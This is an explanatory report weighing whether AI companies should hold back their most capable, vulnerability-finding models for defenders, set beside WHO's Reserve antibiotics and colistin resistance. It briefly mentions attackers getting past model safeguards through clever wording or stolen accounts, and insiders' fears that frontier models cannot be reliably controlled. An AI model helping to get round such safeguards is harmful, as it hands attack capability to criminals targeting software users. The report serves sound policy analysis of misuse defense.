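# Should AI companies hold back their most capable models for defense against misuse?

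## The proposal and what it would have to achieve

In 2026 some AI companies began to withhold their most capable models from the public and give them first, or only, to people who defend against attacks. The practice has gone furthest in computer security, because a model that can find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) finds them equally well for people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drew wide attention to the practice in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Doctors have long done something similar by saving some antibiotics for infections that other drugs no longer cure.

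The question arises when a company finishes training a model and its tests show that the model finds vulnerabilities that no released model finds. A released model is one the public can use through a service or by download. The new model also writes exploits, which are working code that uses a vulnerability to attack. A general release would give criminals these abilities at the same time as everyone else. Withholding the model from everyone would deprive defenders of it, and another developer will probably train an equally capable model before long. Some companies have instead made such a model a reserve model, which the developer withholds from the public and uses, or lets others use, for defense.

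### Three policies

Holding back the most capable models for defense could mean any of three policies, and people often use arguments for one to support another. Under a permanent reserve, the company never releases its strongest model, so that defenders always have a better one than attackers do. It may still release older models as newer ones overtake them. Under a head start, defenders get the model for a limited time before the public does. Under tiered access, the public gets the model with its dangerous abilities blocked, and the company unblocks them for users it has vetted. The company blocks these abilities with safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks.

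For example, suppose thousands of programs use the same library to open video files, and the library contains an error. Anyone who knew of it could take over a computer by sending its owner a specially made video. No human has noticed the error, and no released model can find it.

Under a permanent reserve, the company or its partners run the new model on the library, find the error and report it to the library's maintainers. If they never check this library, the error remains, but attackers can't use the company's best model to find it and have to wait for an equal model from somewhere else. Under a head start of, say, three months, the outcome depends on what the partners check in that time. If they find the error and users install the fix, the later release does no damage here. If they spend the three months on other software, the first person to search the library with the released model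 may be a criminal. Under tiered access, the model refuses a stranger who asks it to search the library for errors but gives the library's maintainer a full answer. The protection depends on how good the safeguards and vetting are. An attacker who words the request cleverly or steals a maintainer's password may get the full answer too.

Companies also combine these policies. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic planned to release Mythos Preview to selected partners first, then make models of that class widely available after trying out new safeguards on a less dangerous model. A permanent reserve has become a real possibility more recently. In November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep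 them for internal use. Their main worry was that the companies cannot reliably control these models, rather than that outsiders would misuse them. A model kept internal for that reason defends nobody unless someone uses it for defense, and using it raises the control problem again. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### From discovery to installed patch

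All three policies assume that defenders can turn a discovery into protection, which takes several steps by different people. Someone first has to check that the finding is real, since a model produces many crashes and suspected flaws that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how outside security firms help to sort Claude's findings and privately notify the maintainers of the affected projects. The maintainers can then write a fix, or patch, before attackers learn of the problem. Disclosure, the publication of the vulnerability, follows after a set period, usually with the patch and a standard identifier called a CVE number. Finders typically allow 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets shorter targets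 of 30 days for vulnerabilities of critical or high severity and 45 for the rest, or the release of a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Until they do, the patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the error was.

Backlogs form along this path. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Some maintainers may have had their reports for only a few weeks, and others may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so the true share could be higher. Installing patches is also slow. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the 2026 edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's annual breach study put the median time to full patching at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. In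 2025, the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

Attackers often start before there is a patch to install. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. A vulnerability that attackers use before anyone has disclosed or fixed it is called a zero-day. A reserve model has most to offer against zero-days, because defenders who search first can fix vulnerabilities that attackers have not yet found. It does much less to shorten the weeks between a patch's release and its installation, and a large number of new findings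 may well lengthen them. The Verizon and Mandiant figures cover the period before Mythos Preview, so the delays predate it.

A developer's control over a model after release depends on how users get access to it. If the model is offered as a service, users send requests to computers that the company controls, and the company can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards, close an account or take the model down. Users of an open-weight model download its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Tiered access therefore works only for a service, and if defenders' head start ends with an open-weight release, the developer cannot restore it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats open-weight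 release as a special case because it cannot be undone. If a model gives real help toward a catastrophe, it may be too late to act once the first misuse is discovered. The essay still opposes closing off frontier models permanently, and proposes different thresholds for offering a model as a service and for making it available to download.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known early attempt to hold back a language model was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure",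 a phrase from computer security. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the issue.

In May the company turned this refusal into a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and sharing the largest ones with partners who studied misuse and detection. The purpose, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), was to leave time between releases to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The full model came out in November, nine months after the announcement.

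Critics thought the delay was useless because it was easy to get around. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described rebuilding the full model at Brown University while OpenAI was still withholding it, and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown researchers, also objected in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding large models slowed down countermeasures more than imitators, because the models were the best available tools for recognizing text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that replication was easy but thought the precedent might be useful for later projects.

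Cohen's second objection contains an early form of the idea that strong models can defend against weaker ones, and the results OpenAI published in November lend that idea some support. Detectors became more accurate and robust when OpenAI trained them on the output of larger models. But the company's detector caught only about 95 percent of the full model's text, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The episode proves little about harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but that may be only because GPT-2 was not much use to criminals. The episode is more informative about the lead, the time between a reserve model gaining an ability and attackers getting a model with the same ability. Several groups had caught up with OpenAI within about six months, including one led by two master's students, and an attacker of similar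 skill could presumably have done the same.

Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that these arguments might not apply to AI. In their framework, publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers to the extent that they can use it and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders to the extent that a good defense exists and spreads cheaply. Publishing software vulnerabilities tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane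 and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often be similarly hard to fix. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software patch can remove. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

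Their argument supports withholding, but it also limits what a reserve model could achieve. Where no affordable defense exists, a better model can do little for defenders. Errors in code are a more favorable case because they consider patching quick and easy, so a model that finds those errors could help. But the Verizon figures suggest that this view of patching fits a phone that updates itself overnight better than a company's network.

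For several years, AI companies instead tested their models before launch, trained them to refuse dangerous requests and then released them. The Decoder traces this development from GPT-3 onward. The companies' decisions depended mainly on the harm a user might do, and much less on which defenders could have used a blocked ability.

A June 2025 proposal for "differential access" would shape access to AI systems with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. According to the proposal, restriction has limits because attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the best, steal a better one or, if they are states, build their own. A developer that denies an ability to everybody therefore risks an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have the ability and defenders do not.

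Under the proposal, the developer first measures what the model can do, on a scale that runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, and lets the highest score in any area decide. It then has three options:

- Promote access, for modest abilities. The developer releases the model openly or even pays defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access, for abilities in the middle. A maker of operating systems might get nearly everything. An independent researcher might get enough to demonstrate that an exploit works, without help in planning a campaign against a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its safeguards on.
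- Deny by default, for abilities that would give a small criminal group the reach of a state. Only a few defenders get in, under close supervision.

The proposal favors defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but many of them lack the staff and money to run even basic security tools. An acknowledged drawback of the strictest option is that it shuts out small security companies and independent researchers who are skilled but have no large institution behind them. None of the options would restrict access permanently. Under managed access, for instance, more defenders could gain access over time as others fix existing vulnerabilities.

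### Coherence and stability

The first of two tests for such a policy is coherence, meaning whether a stronger withheld model really counters the harm that weaker released models can do. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers the argument that the best models can defend against anything less advanced, for example by using one generation of a model to stop hackers who have the previous one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. The error in the video library is a good example, because once users have installed the patch, the quality of the attacker's model no longer matters for that error. But someone has to examine the library first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) objects that a single company has limited staff, money and expertise and will miss flaws, including some in the software that runs hospitals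 and power grids.

Stability means that the arrangement can continue. The lead has to last, access has to stay narrow, and the holder has to keep accepting burdens such as lost sales and the work of vetting users. On the lead, Toner observes that the best model of the day becomes ever more expensive to train, while any fixed level of ability becomes rapidly cheaper. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model with enough ability for the attack, which doesn't have to be the best in existence. Toner therefore treats the lead as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to prepare, and would use it for training infrastructure operators and planning for recovery as well as for AI tools. Supporters of a permanent reserve can correctly reply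 that each new model renews the lead, but this helps only if the newer model can stop what the older one does, so the reply depends on coherence.

The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Schneier on Security notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it. The danger with narrow access is leakage, in which something held in reserve spreads into routine or unauthorized use.

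The two tests conflict. A reserve that few people use protects little. Each additional defender with access can protect more software, but also gives attackers another account to steal and adds a customer who would like to use the model for everyday work. With enough defenders, the reserve is close to a general release. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that tiered access prevents defenders whom no company selected from scanning their own code, without stopping attackers from obtaining capable models. A developer can ease the conflict by keeping the model to itself and sharing what the model finds, so that everyone gets the patches. Its own limited staff would then have to do the searching for the whole world.

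## WHO's Reserve antibiotics: the rules and how closely they are followed

Figures on last-resort antibiotics in European hospitals go back to 2010, long enough to show whether access to a reserve stays restricted. Doctors withhold an antibiotic for a different reason than an AI company would withhold a model. The drug becomes less effective with use, because each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply.

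### Access, Watch and Reserve

In 2017 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) divided antibiotics into three groups called Access, Watch and Reserve (AWaRe). The same committee chooses the drugs on WHO's model list of essential medicines, which countries use as a guide for their own lists. According to *WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics* (Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2025), the committee wanted to identify the antibiotics that matter most for human health and to support stewardship (rules and supervision meant to keep antibiotics effective by limiting when doctors use them) and surveillance (tracking how much of each drug a country uses). The classification at first covered only antibiotics on the model list. WHO extended it to others in 2019 and had classified 268 antibiotics by 2025.

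WHO groups antibiotics largely by how strongly their use tends to promote resistance. Access antibiotics, such as amoxicillin, act on a narrow range of bacteria, generally cost less and have fewer side effects, and carry a lower risk of resistance. WHO recommends them for most common infections. Watch antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin and meropenem, carry a higher risk of resistance, and doctors use them more often for sicker patients in hospital. Reserve antibiotics are meant to be used only as a last resort.

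*The WHO AWaRe (Access, Watch, Reserve) antibiotic book* (Zanichelli, Sharland and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis that provides some evidence for this ranking. People who had taken Watch antibiotics had about twice the risk of later carrying, or falling ill with, bacteria that resist several drugs. The underlying studies had limitations. Very sick patients are more likely both to receive strong antibiotics and to catch resistant bacteria in hospital, which may account for part of the difference.

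WHO recommends amoxicillin for a patient with mild pneumonia caught outside a hospital. For an adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it recommends a Watch drug such as ceftriaxone together with an Access drug such as gentamicin. It advises considering a Reserve drug such as colistin only if the bacteria resist the usual treatments or the doctor has reason to suspect that they do.

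Since 2019, WHO has defined Reserve antibiotics as drugs only for patients with a confirmed or suspected life-threatening infection caused by multidrug-resistant bacteria, and only when the alternatives have failed or are unsuitable. To be on the essential medicines list, a Reserve drug must also have proven activity against bacteria that WHO ranks as a critical or high priority. Ten of the 50 antibiotics on the 2025 list are Reserve drugs. WHO classifies another 20 antibiotics as Reserve for stewardship and surveillance but doesn't list them as essential.

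All of this is guidance. WHO cannot stop a doctor from prescribing a Reserve drug, and it is up to governments and hospitals to turn the conditions into enforced rules.

The main international target is for Access drugs. In 2024 the member states of the United Nations committed to raising them to 70 percent of all human antibiotic use by 2030. The European Union has its own target of at least 65 percent, and *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) puts the EU's share at 62.5 percent in 2025, one percentage point higher than the year before. These targets limit Watch and Reserve drugs taken together, so a country can make progress towards them while its use of Reserve drugs grows, as happened in Ireland. According to *Surveillance of Antimicrobial Consumption*, a page from HPSC, the Irish public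 health surveillance center, the share of Access drugs has been increasing in recent years and Reserve drugs passed 4 percent for the first time in 2025, while the share of Watch drugs fell.

### Weaknesses in the definition

WHO staff and outside experts have criticized the definition of a Reserve drug. In a November 2025 paper, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that "multidrug-resistant" has no internationally agreed definition, so two hospitals could follow the same rule and give these drugs to different kinds of patients. The phrase "confirmed or suspected" is also unclear, because it could refer to either the life-threatening infection or the resistant bacteria.

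The second ambiguity matters because doctors often have to act before they know what they are treating. A laboratory may need days to identify the bacteria and test which drugs kill them, and a patient with sepsis cannot wait that long. The doctor therefore starts with the drug most likely to work, a practice called empiric treatment. Most Reserve drugs lack high-quality clinical evidence on when empiric use is appropriate. A doctor who suspects resistant bacteria can thus stay within the rule while relying mostly on judgment, and a more anxious doctor may prescribe a Reserve drug to a patient when a more cautious one would not.

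Another problem with requiring proven activity against priority bacteria is that it doesn't distinguish Reserve drugs from Watch drugs. WHO drew up its list of priority bacteria to guide research into new drugs, and Watch antibiotics can still cure some of the infections these bacteria cause. Vancomycin, for example, works against methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), which WHO ranks as a high priority. It is also unclear whether success in a laboratory dish is enough or whether the drug must have worked in patients.

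The definition also suits rich countries better than poor ones. In a hospital with few drugs, vancomycin or a carbapenem (the family of Watch antibiotics that includes meropenem) may be the last resort, whatever group WHO puts it in. The expert committee considered revising the definition in 2025 but postponed the decision until after a structured review with broad consultation. It expects to discuss a proposal for a new definition, and possibly a new selection of Reserve drugs, at its next meeting in 2027.

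### Growth in European hospitals

*Trends in the hospital-sector consumption of the WHO AWaRe Reserve group antibiotics* (Benkő, Matuz and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed figures on the use of Reserve drugs over time. It uses sales and reimbursement records from 23 European countries and counts defined daily doses, a standard unit roughly equal to one day of treatment for an adult. Average hospital use of Reserve antibiotics nearly tripled between 2010 and 2018, from 0.017 to 0.050 doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day. Fifteen countries had a statistically significant increase, and none had a significant decrease.

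In 2018 these drugs still made up only 2.8 percent of the antibiotics used in hospitals. Even so, this came to an estimated 790,000 to 1.18 million courses of treatment a year across the region. Colistin, linezolid, daptomycin and tigecycline accounted for 91 percent of the use.

AWaRe can't fairly be blamed for this growth, because no official Reserve group existed for most of the period. The researchers applied WHO's 2019 list to earlier years, so the figures show what happened to last-resort drugs under whatever rules each hospital had.

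Use of Reserve antibiotics has kept growing since WHO created the group. ECDC's *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)* (2025), the yearly report of the EU's disease control agency, put their share of hospital antibiotics at 5.4 percent in 2024. That figure uses a newer WHO list and a different set of countries from the 2018 figure, so the two don't show that the share doubled. Using the same list throughout, the report also found a significant upward trend from 2020 to 2024, although the pandemic disrupted antibiotic use at the start of that period. Total antibiotic consumption in the EU fell by 6.9 percent in 2025, but Giske and colleagues still describe hospitals' growing reliance on Reserve drugs as a concern.

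In 2024 the average Reserve share of hospital antibiotics ranged from 0.7 percent in one country to 14.4 percent in another. Spain now leads the EU in hospital use of last-resort antibiotics, according to Redacción Médica's *España reduce el consumo de antibióticos más que Europa* (2026).

### Need or misuse

These increases do not by themselves prove leakage, because even a hospital that follows the rules will use more Reserve drugs if more of its patients have infections that nothing else can cure.

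Some of the growth looks like a response to need. Bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems often require last-resort drugs, and their estimated rate in the EU was 72 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019. Similarly, the share of enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, that resisted vancomycin rose from 5.6 percent in 2010 to 17.3 percent in 2018. Linezolid treats these resistant bacteria, and use of it and its close relatives roughly doubled over the same period.

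Colistin use about quadrupled between 2010 and 2018, but Benkő and colleagues found that trends in resistance could explain only part of the increase. Among the bacteria that doctors mainly treat with colistin, combined resistance to several drugs was rising only in *Klebsiella*. Such resistant bacteria were also common in Italy, yet its hospitals used much less colistin than those in Greece and Spain. Greek and Spanish doctors may have prescribed it for more conditions or at higher doses. Their patients may also have had more resistant infections than the official figures show, since those figures cover only invasive infections such as those of the blood.

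In 2018 Greece used about 42 times as many Reserve antibiotics per inhabitant as the lowest-using country, a much wider gap than the researchers had expected from earlier work on antibiotics in general. They found no association between a country's overall antibiotic use in hospitals and its Reserve use, though they had expected one because heavy use promotes resistance. Greece had the highest Reserve use but below-average hospital use overall, and the United Kingdom had the reverse pattern. Differences in resistance and in prescribing habits probably each explain some of the variation.

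Sales records can't separate real need for Reserve antibiotics from unnecessary use, because they contain no patient data. To judge whether a prescription was justified, a researcher would need to know the diagnosis, the laboratory results and which other drugs the patient could have taken. The EU does not measure appropriate prescribing in this way and has no target for it. Reserve use in Europe has probably grown for both reasons, but the share of each is unknown. Unnecessary use can also create real need later by breeding resistance to the Reserve drugs themselves.

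### How hospitals enforce restriction

A hospital can enforce WHO's conditions by having its pharmacy release a Reserve drug only after an infectious disease specialist or a specially trained pharmacist has reviewed and approved the case. The reviewer may ask what the laboratory found, why a Watch drug would not work and how long the treatment should last. Because this review can delay treatment, hospitals often allow the first doses without approval in an emergency and require it for the rest of the course.

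Other hospitals let doctors prescribe freely and have a stewardship team review the prescriptions soon afterwards. The team may recommend a narrower drug or a shorter course, and the treating doctor decides whether to accept. This avoids delaying treatment, but the patient has already received the Reserve drug by the time the team reviews the prescription. Some laboratories also discourage unnecessary use by withholding test results for Reserve drugs unless the bacteria resist the ordinary ones.

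*Antimicrobial Consumption and Resistance Dynamics Across Healthcare Level* (Raut, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prescribing restrictions and later review with feedback both reduce inappropriate use. It is a narrative review without a formal systematic method, so it is weak evidence on how large the effect is or which approach works better.

A children's hospital in Barcelona shows how hard it is to judge such a program even with good data. Vall d'Hebron, which has 194 beds for children, started a stewardship program in 2015 that advised doctors but did not restrict what they could prescribe. Specialists trained staff, wrote treatment protocols and met regularly with the wards to discuss their prescriptions. *Five-Year Evaluation of the PROA-NEN Pediatric Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Fernández-Polo, Melendo-Perez and colleagues, 2024) compared the years from 2015 to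 2019.

The Reserve share of antibiotic use stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 percent for four years, then rose to 3.7 percent in 2019. Total antibiotic use also rose that year, so the number of days children spent on Reserve drugs roughly doubled. Most of the increase seems to have come from polymyxins, the family that includes colistin. Their use rose from 0.63 to 1.60 days of treatment per 100 days patients spent in the hospital.

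The researchers still describe the balance between the three groups as stable over the whole period. They attribute the rise in total use in 2019 to more complex cases, including more transplants and patients with cancers and blood disorders, and longer stays by patients with cystic fibrosis. The longer stays could well explain the polymyxin use, since colistin, a polymyxin, is a common treatment for the chronic lung infections that cystic fibrosis causes. But the researchers' own measure of case complexity did not correlate with total antimicrobial use over the years.

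Prescribing quality also seemed to be improving. The researchers assessed 1,013 antibiotic prescriptions on sample days and rated about 90 percent as appropriate in 2018 and 2019, up from 77.5 percent in the first two years. This suggests that doctors were not becoming less careful in general. But the assessment covered all antibiotics and looked at whether dose, duration and route followed the protocols. Reserve drugs were so rare that the sample probably contained only a few dozen prescriptions for them, too few to show whether doctors had begun to use them too readily. The study also had no comparison hospital, so Reserve use might have grown faster without the program. It cannot show what requiring approval would have done.

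National governments rarely set targets specifically for Reserve drugs. Diaz Högberg, Vlahović-Palčevski and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping nationally adopted targets for antimicrobial consumption and stewardship indicators*, surveyed 25 European countries and found 67 national targets in 16 of them. Of these, 73 percent concerned the amounts or types of antibiotics the population uses, and only 9 percent concerned stewardship arrangements. None of the population-wide targets applies to the Reserve group alone. Ireland, for instance, sets a combined limit for Watch and Reserve drugs outside hospitals, and France sets one for a broader group of hospital antibiotics that includes colistin and linezolid. A hospital can therefore help its country meet all these targets while giving Reserve drugs to the wrong patients.

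### Patients who go without

A reserve also fails when people who meet the conditions cannot get the drug. The best published estimate for poorer countries comes from a 2025 modeling study in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, led by the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a nonprofit that develops antibiotics and works to improve access to them. The study covered eight low- and middle-income countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers estimated that these countries had about 1.5 million infections with carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, such as *Klebsiella*, in 2019. The countries had bought enough of the drugs that still work against such bacteria to treat only 6.9 percent of the infections.

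The method is indirect because it compares an estimated number of infections with sales. If some of the drugs went to patients who didn't need them, the share of infections treated properly was even lower. The shortfall also has causes besides stewardship. A patient may never reach a hospital, the hospital may have no laboratory that can detect resistance, the manufacturer may not have registered the drug in that country, or the family may be unable to pay. Relaxing the conditions for use would not solve any of these problems.

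A study published in August 2026 estimated how much of each antibiotic group 186 countries and territories should use, based on their levels of infection and resistance. It compared these estimates with actual use in the 67 where that was possible. Of these, 36 used less of the Reserve group than the estimated optimum, and 66 used too much of the Watch group. The Microbiologist quotes one of the study's co-authors, the Oxford health economist Koen Pouwels, who calls the 70 percent Access target an important starting point but says that such targets "cannot tell countries how much of each AWaRe antibiotic group they actually need".

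Underuse and misuse can occur in the same country. A private hospital in a large city may give Reserve drugs to patients who could do without them, while a rural clinic has none. National totals don't show this, so a low total is poor evidence of good stewardship. SECURE, a joint project of WHO and GARDP, tries to both expand access to essential antibiotics and ensure appropriate use. The two aims depend on each other, because a clinic that receives a Reserve drug but has no diagnostic tests cannot reliably tell which patients need it.

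### Who pays for restraint

Whether a reserve lasts depends partly on who bears the cost of leaving it unused. Drug companies normally recover their research spending by selling doses, while stewardship tries to keep the number of doses small. This conflict is greatest for new drugs. Doctors may save a new antibiotic for the future, and its patent may have expired by the time resistance makes it widely necessary. Restricting colistin costs its manufacturers comparatively little because the drug is decades old and off patent.

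The American company Achaogen, which developed plazomicin, is the best-known example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections. Achaogen sold less than $1 million worth of it that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. A few months later, WHO added plazomicin to its essential medicines list, where it is now one of ten Reserve drugs.

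Restraint was only part of the reason the company failed. The FDA had declined to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections, where doctors had fewer alternatives, and hospitals could often treat urinary infections with cheaper drugs. Other companies bought the rights, so the drug survived. But the case showed investors that a company can win approval for an antibiotic WHO considers essential and still fail within a year.

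The United Kingdom has tried to remedy this by paying for access to a drug instead of for each dose. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying fixed fees for two Reserve drugs, cefiderocol from the Japanese company Shionogi and ceftazidime-avibactam from Pfizer. It paid up to £10 million a year for each, however much doctors used. Each company receives a predictable income and gains nothing in England by promoting wider use. In 2024 the health service opened a permanent scheme for the whole United Kingdom, with fees of up to £20 million a year for each drug.

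The pilot showed that a health service can put a value on a drug it hopes to use rarely, and that large companies will accept a contract on those terms. It provides little evidence on whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics, because both drugs were already on the market. The United Kingdom accounts for only a few percent of the world's spending on medicines, so a company deciding whether to start work on a new Reserve drug would need to expect similar contracts from several larger countries before the income could replace the sales that stewardship prevents.

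## Colistin and newer last-resort drugs: how resistance followed use

Restricting an antibiotic preserves it only if using it makes it less effective and the restriction covers the people who use it most. Colistin is a good test of both conditions because for about two decades doctors rarely gave it to patients, while farmers fed it to pigs and chickens in large quantities.

### How bacteria become resistant

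A large population of bacteria often includes a few that can survive a given antibiotic because of a chance mutation or a gene acquired from other bacteria. Without the drug, this resistance usually gives them no advantage and may slow their growth slightly. When the drug is used, it kills their competitors, and their descendants take over. This happens wherever the drug reaches bacteria, including harmless gut bacteria that aren't the target of treatment.

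Bacteria pass a mutation in their chromosome only to their descendants. Many resistance genes, however, are on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that a bacterium can copy to its neighbors, sometimes across species. A gene that became common in the bacteria of farm animals can therefore reach bacteria that infect people. One plasmid may also carry resistance to several drugs, so using any one of them helps spread resistance to all of them.

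Colistin works against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group with an extra outer membrane. The drug binds to lipid A, a molecule in that membrane, and pushes aside the magnesium and calcium that hold the membrane together, so the cell leaks and dies (Ahmed, Zhong and colleagues, 2020, *Colistin and its role in the Era of antibiotic resistance*). Bacteria can resist colistin by altering lipid A so that the drug binds to it less well. They sometimes do so without earlier exposure to colistin, so using the drug sparingly cannot prevent every case of resistance, though it can limit how far the resistant bacteria multiply.

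### From hospital to farm and back

Colistin came into medical use in the 1950s. By the mid-1970s doctors had largely abandoned it because it damaged the kidneys and nerves and safer drugs had become available. They kept using it mainly for lung infections in people with cystic fibrosis and in eye and ear drops. In the mid-1990s it returned as a last resort, despite its toxicity, because some bacteria now resisted everything else. According to the review *Antibiotic Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, researchers had documented hardly any resistance to colistin when its use declined in the 1980s. They began to notice patterns of resistance only after its return, though few laboratories had much reason to look for it in between.

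Veterinary use of colistin continued throughout. *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli* describes how farmers in many countries, especially in Asia, routinely mixed low doses into feed to prevent disease and make animals grow faster. An industry forecast for 2015 put worldwide agricultural demand at almost 12,000 tonnes a year, with China as the main source of growth. China did not approve colistin for patients until January 2017, and its hospitals had rarely used the drug before then.

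Routine testing of bacteria from farm animals in China showed that colistin resistance in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, was rising quickly. Mutation seemed an unlikely explanation, since *E. coli* rarely becomes resistant to colistin that way. In a strain from a pig on an intensive farm in Shanghai, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a resistance gene, which they named *mcr-1*, on a plasmid (*Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings*, 2015). All previously known colistin resistance had come from chromosomal mutations, which were often unstable and, unlike plasmids, could not spread between bacteria.

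The *mcr-1* gene produces an enzyme that alters lipid A. In the laboratory, the plasmid moved readily between strains of *E. coli*, and between one in ten and one in a thousand of the receiving cells acquired it. To test whether the gene mattered during treatment, the researchers infected mice and gave them colistin at doses that imitated human treatment. Over 72 hours, the drug reduced a strain without *mcr-1* more than a thousandfold, but reduced the same strain with the gene only a little more than tenfold.

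In stored samples from 2011 to 2014, Liu and colleagues found *mcr-1* in *E. coli* from 21 percent of pigs at slaughter and 15 percent of raw meat samples, but in only about 1 percent of samples from hospital patients with infections. This difference and the rarity of colistin in Chinese hospitals make it likely that the gene spread from animals to people. The evidence is circumstantial, since the patients came from only two hospitals and the meat from one city.

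*The global distribution and spread of the mobilized colistin resistance gene mcr-1* reconstructed the gene's family tree from 457 bacterial genomes and concluded that every copy in circulation descends from a single jump onto mobile DNA, probably between 2002 and 2008. By 2020 researchers had found the gene or its variants in more than 50 countries. Hospital stewardship could have done little to prevent this. Farm use differs from ordinary leakage because it began before doctors treated colistin as a last resort and continued afterward.

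### China's ban

China's agriculture ministry announced in November 2016 that it would withdraw colistin as a feed additive, and the ban took effect on April 30, 2017. Veterinarians could still prescribe the drug for sick animals. *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* notes that farms could also use up colistin produced before the ban.

The broadest evaluation, *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli* by Wang, Xu and colleagues, combined national sales and surveillance records with the team's own samples from farms and hospitals. The table shows its main results and further figures from CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020).

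| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Production of colistin premix for feed | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
| Healthy people carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |
| Colistin resistance among *E. coli* infections in hospitals | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) |

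Resistance fell most in animals that had been fed the drug and least in infected patients. This pattern is consistent with the ban on farm use having caused the decline, but the ban was national, so there was no comparison group, and other causes may have contributed. Carrying *mcr-1* slows bacterial growth, so the gene might have declined anyway. However, resistance in chickens did not decline in five provinces, and colistin-resistant *E. coli* became more common among people in 12 provinces. The researchers suggested that continued treatment of sick animals and growing hospital use might explain these exceptions.

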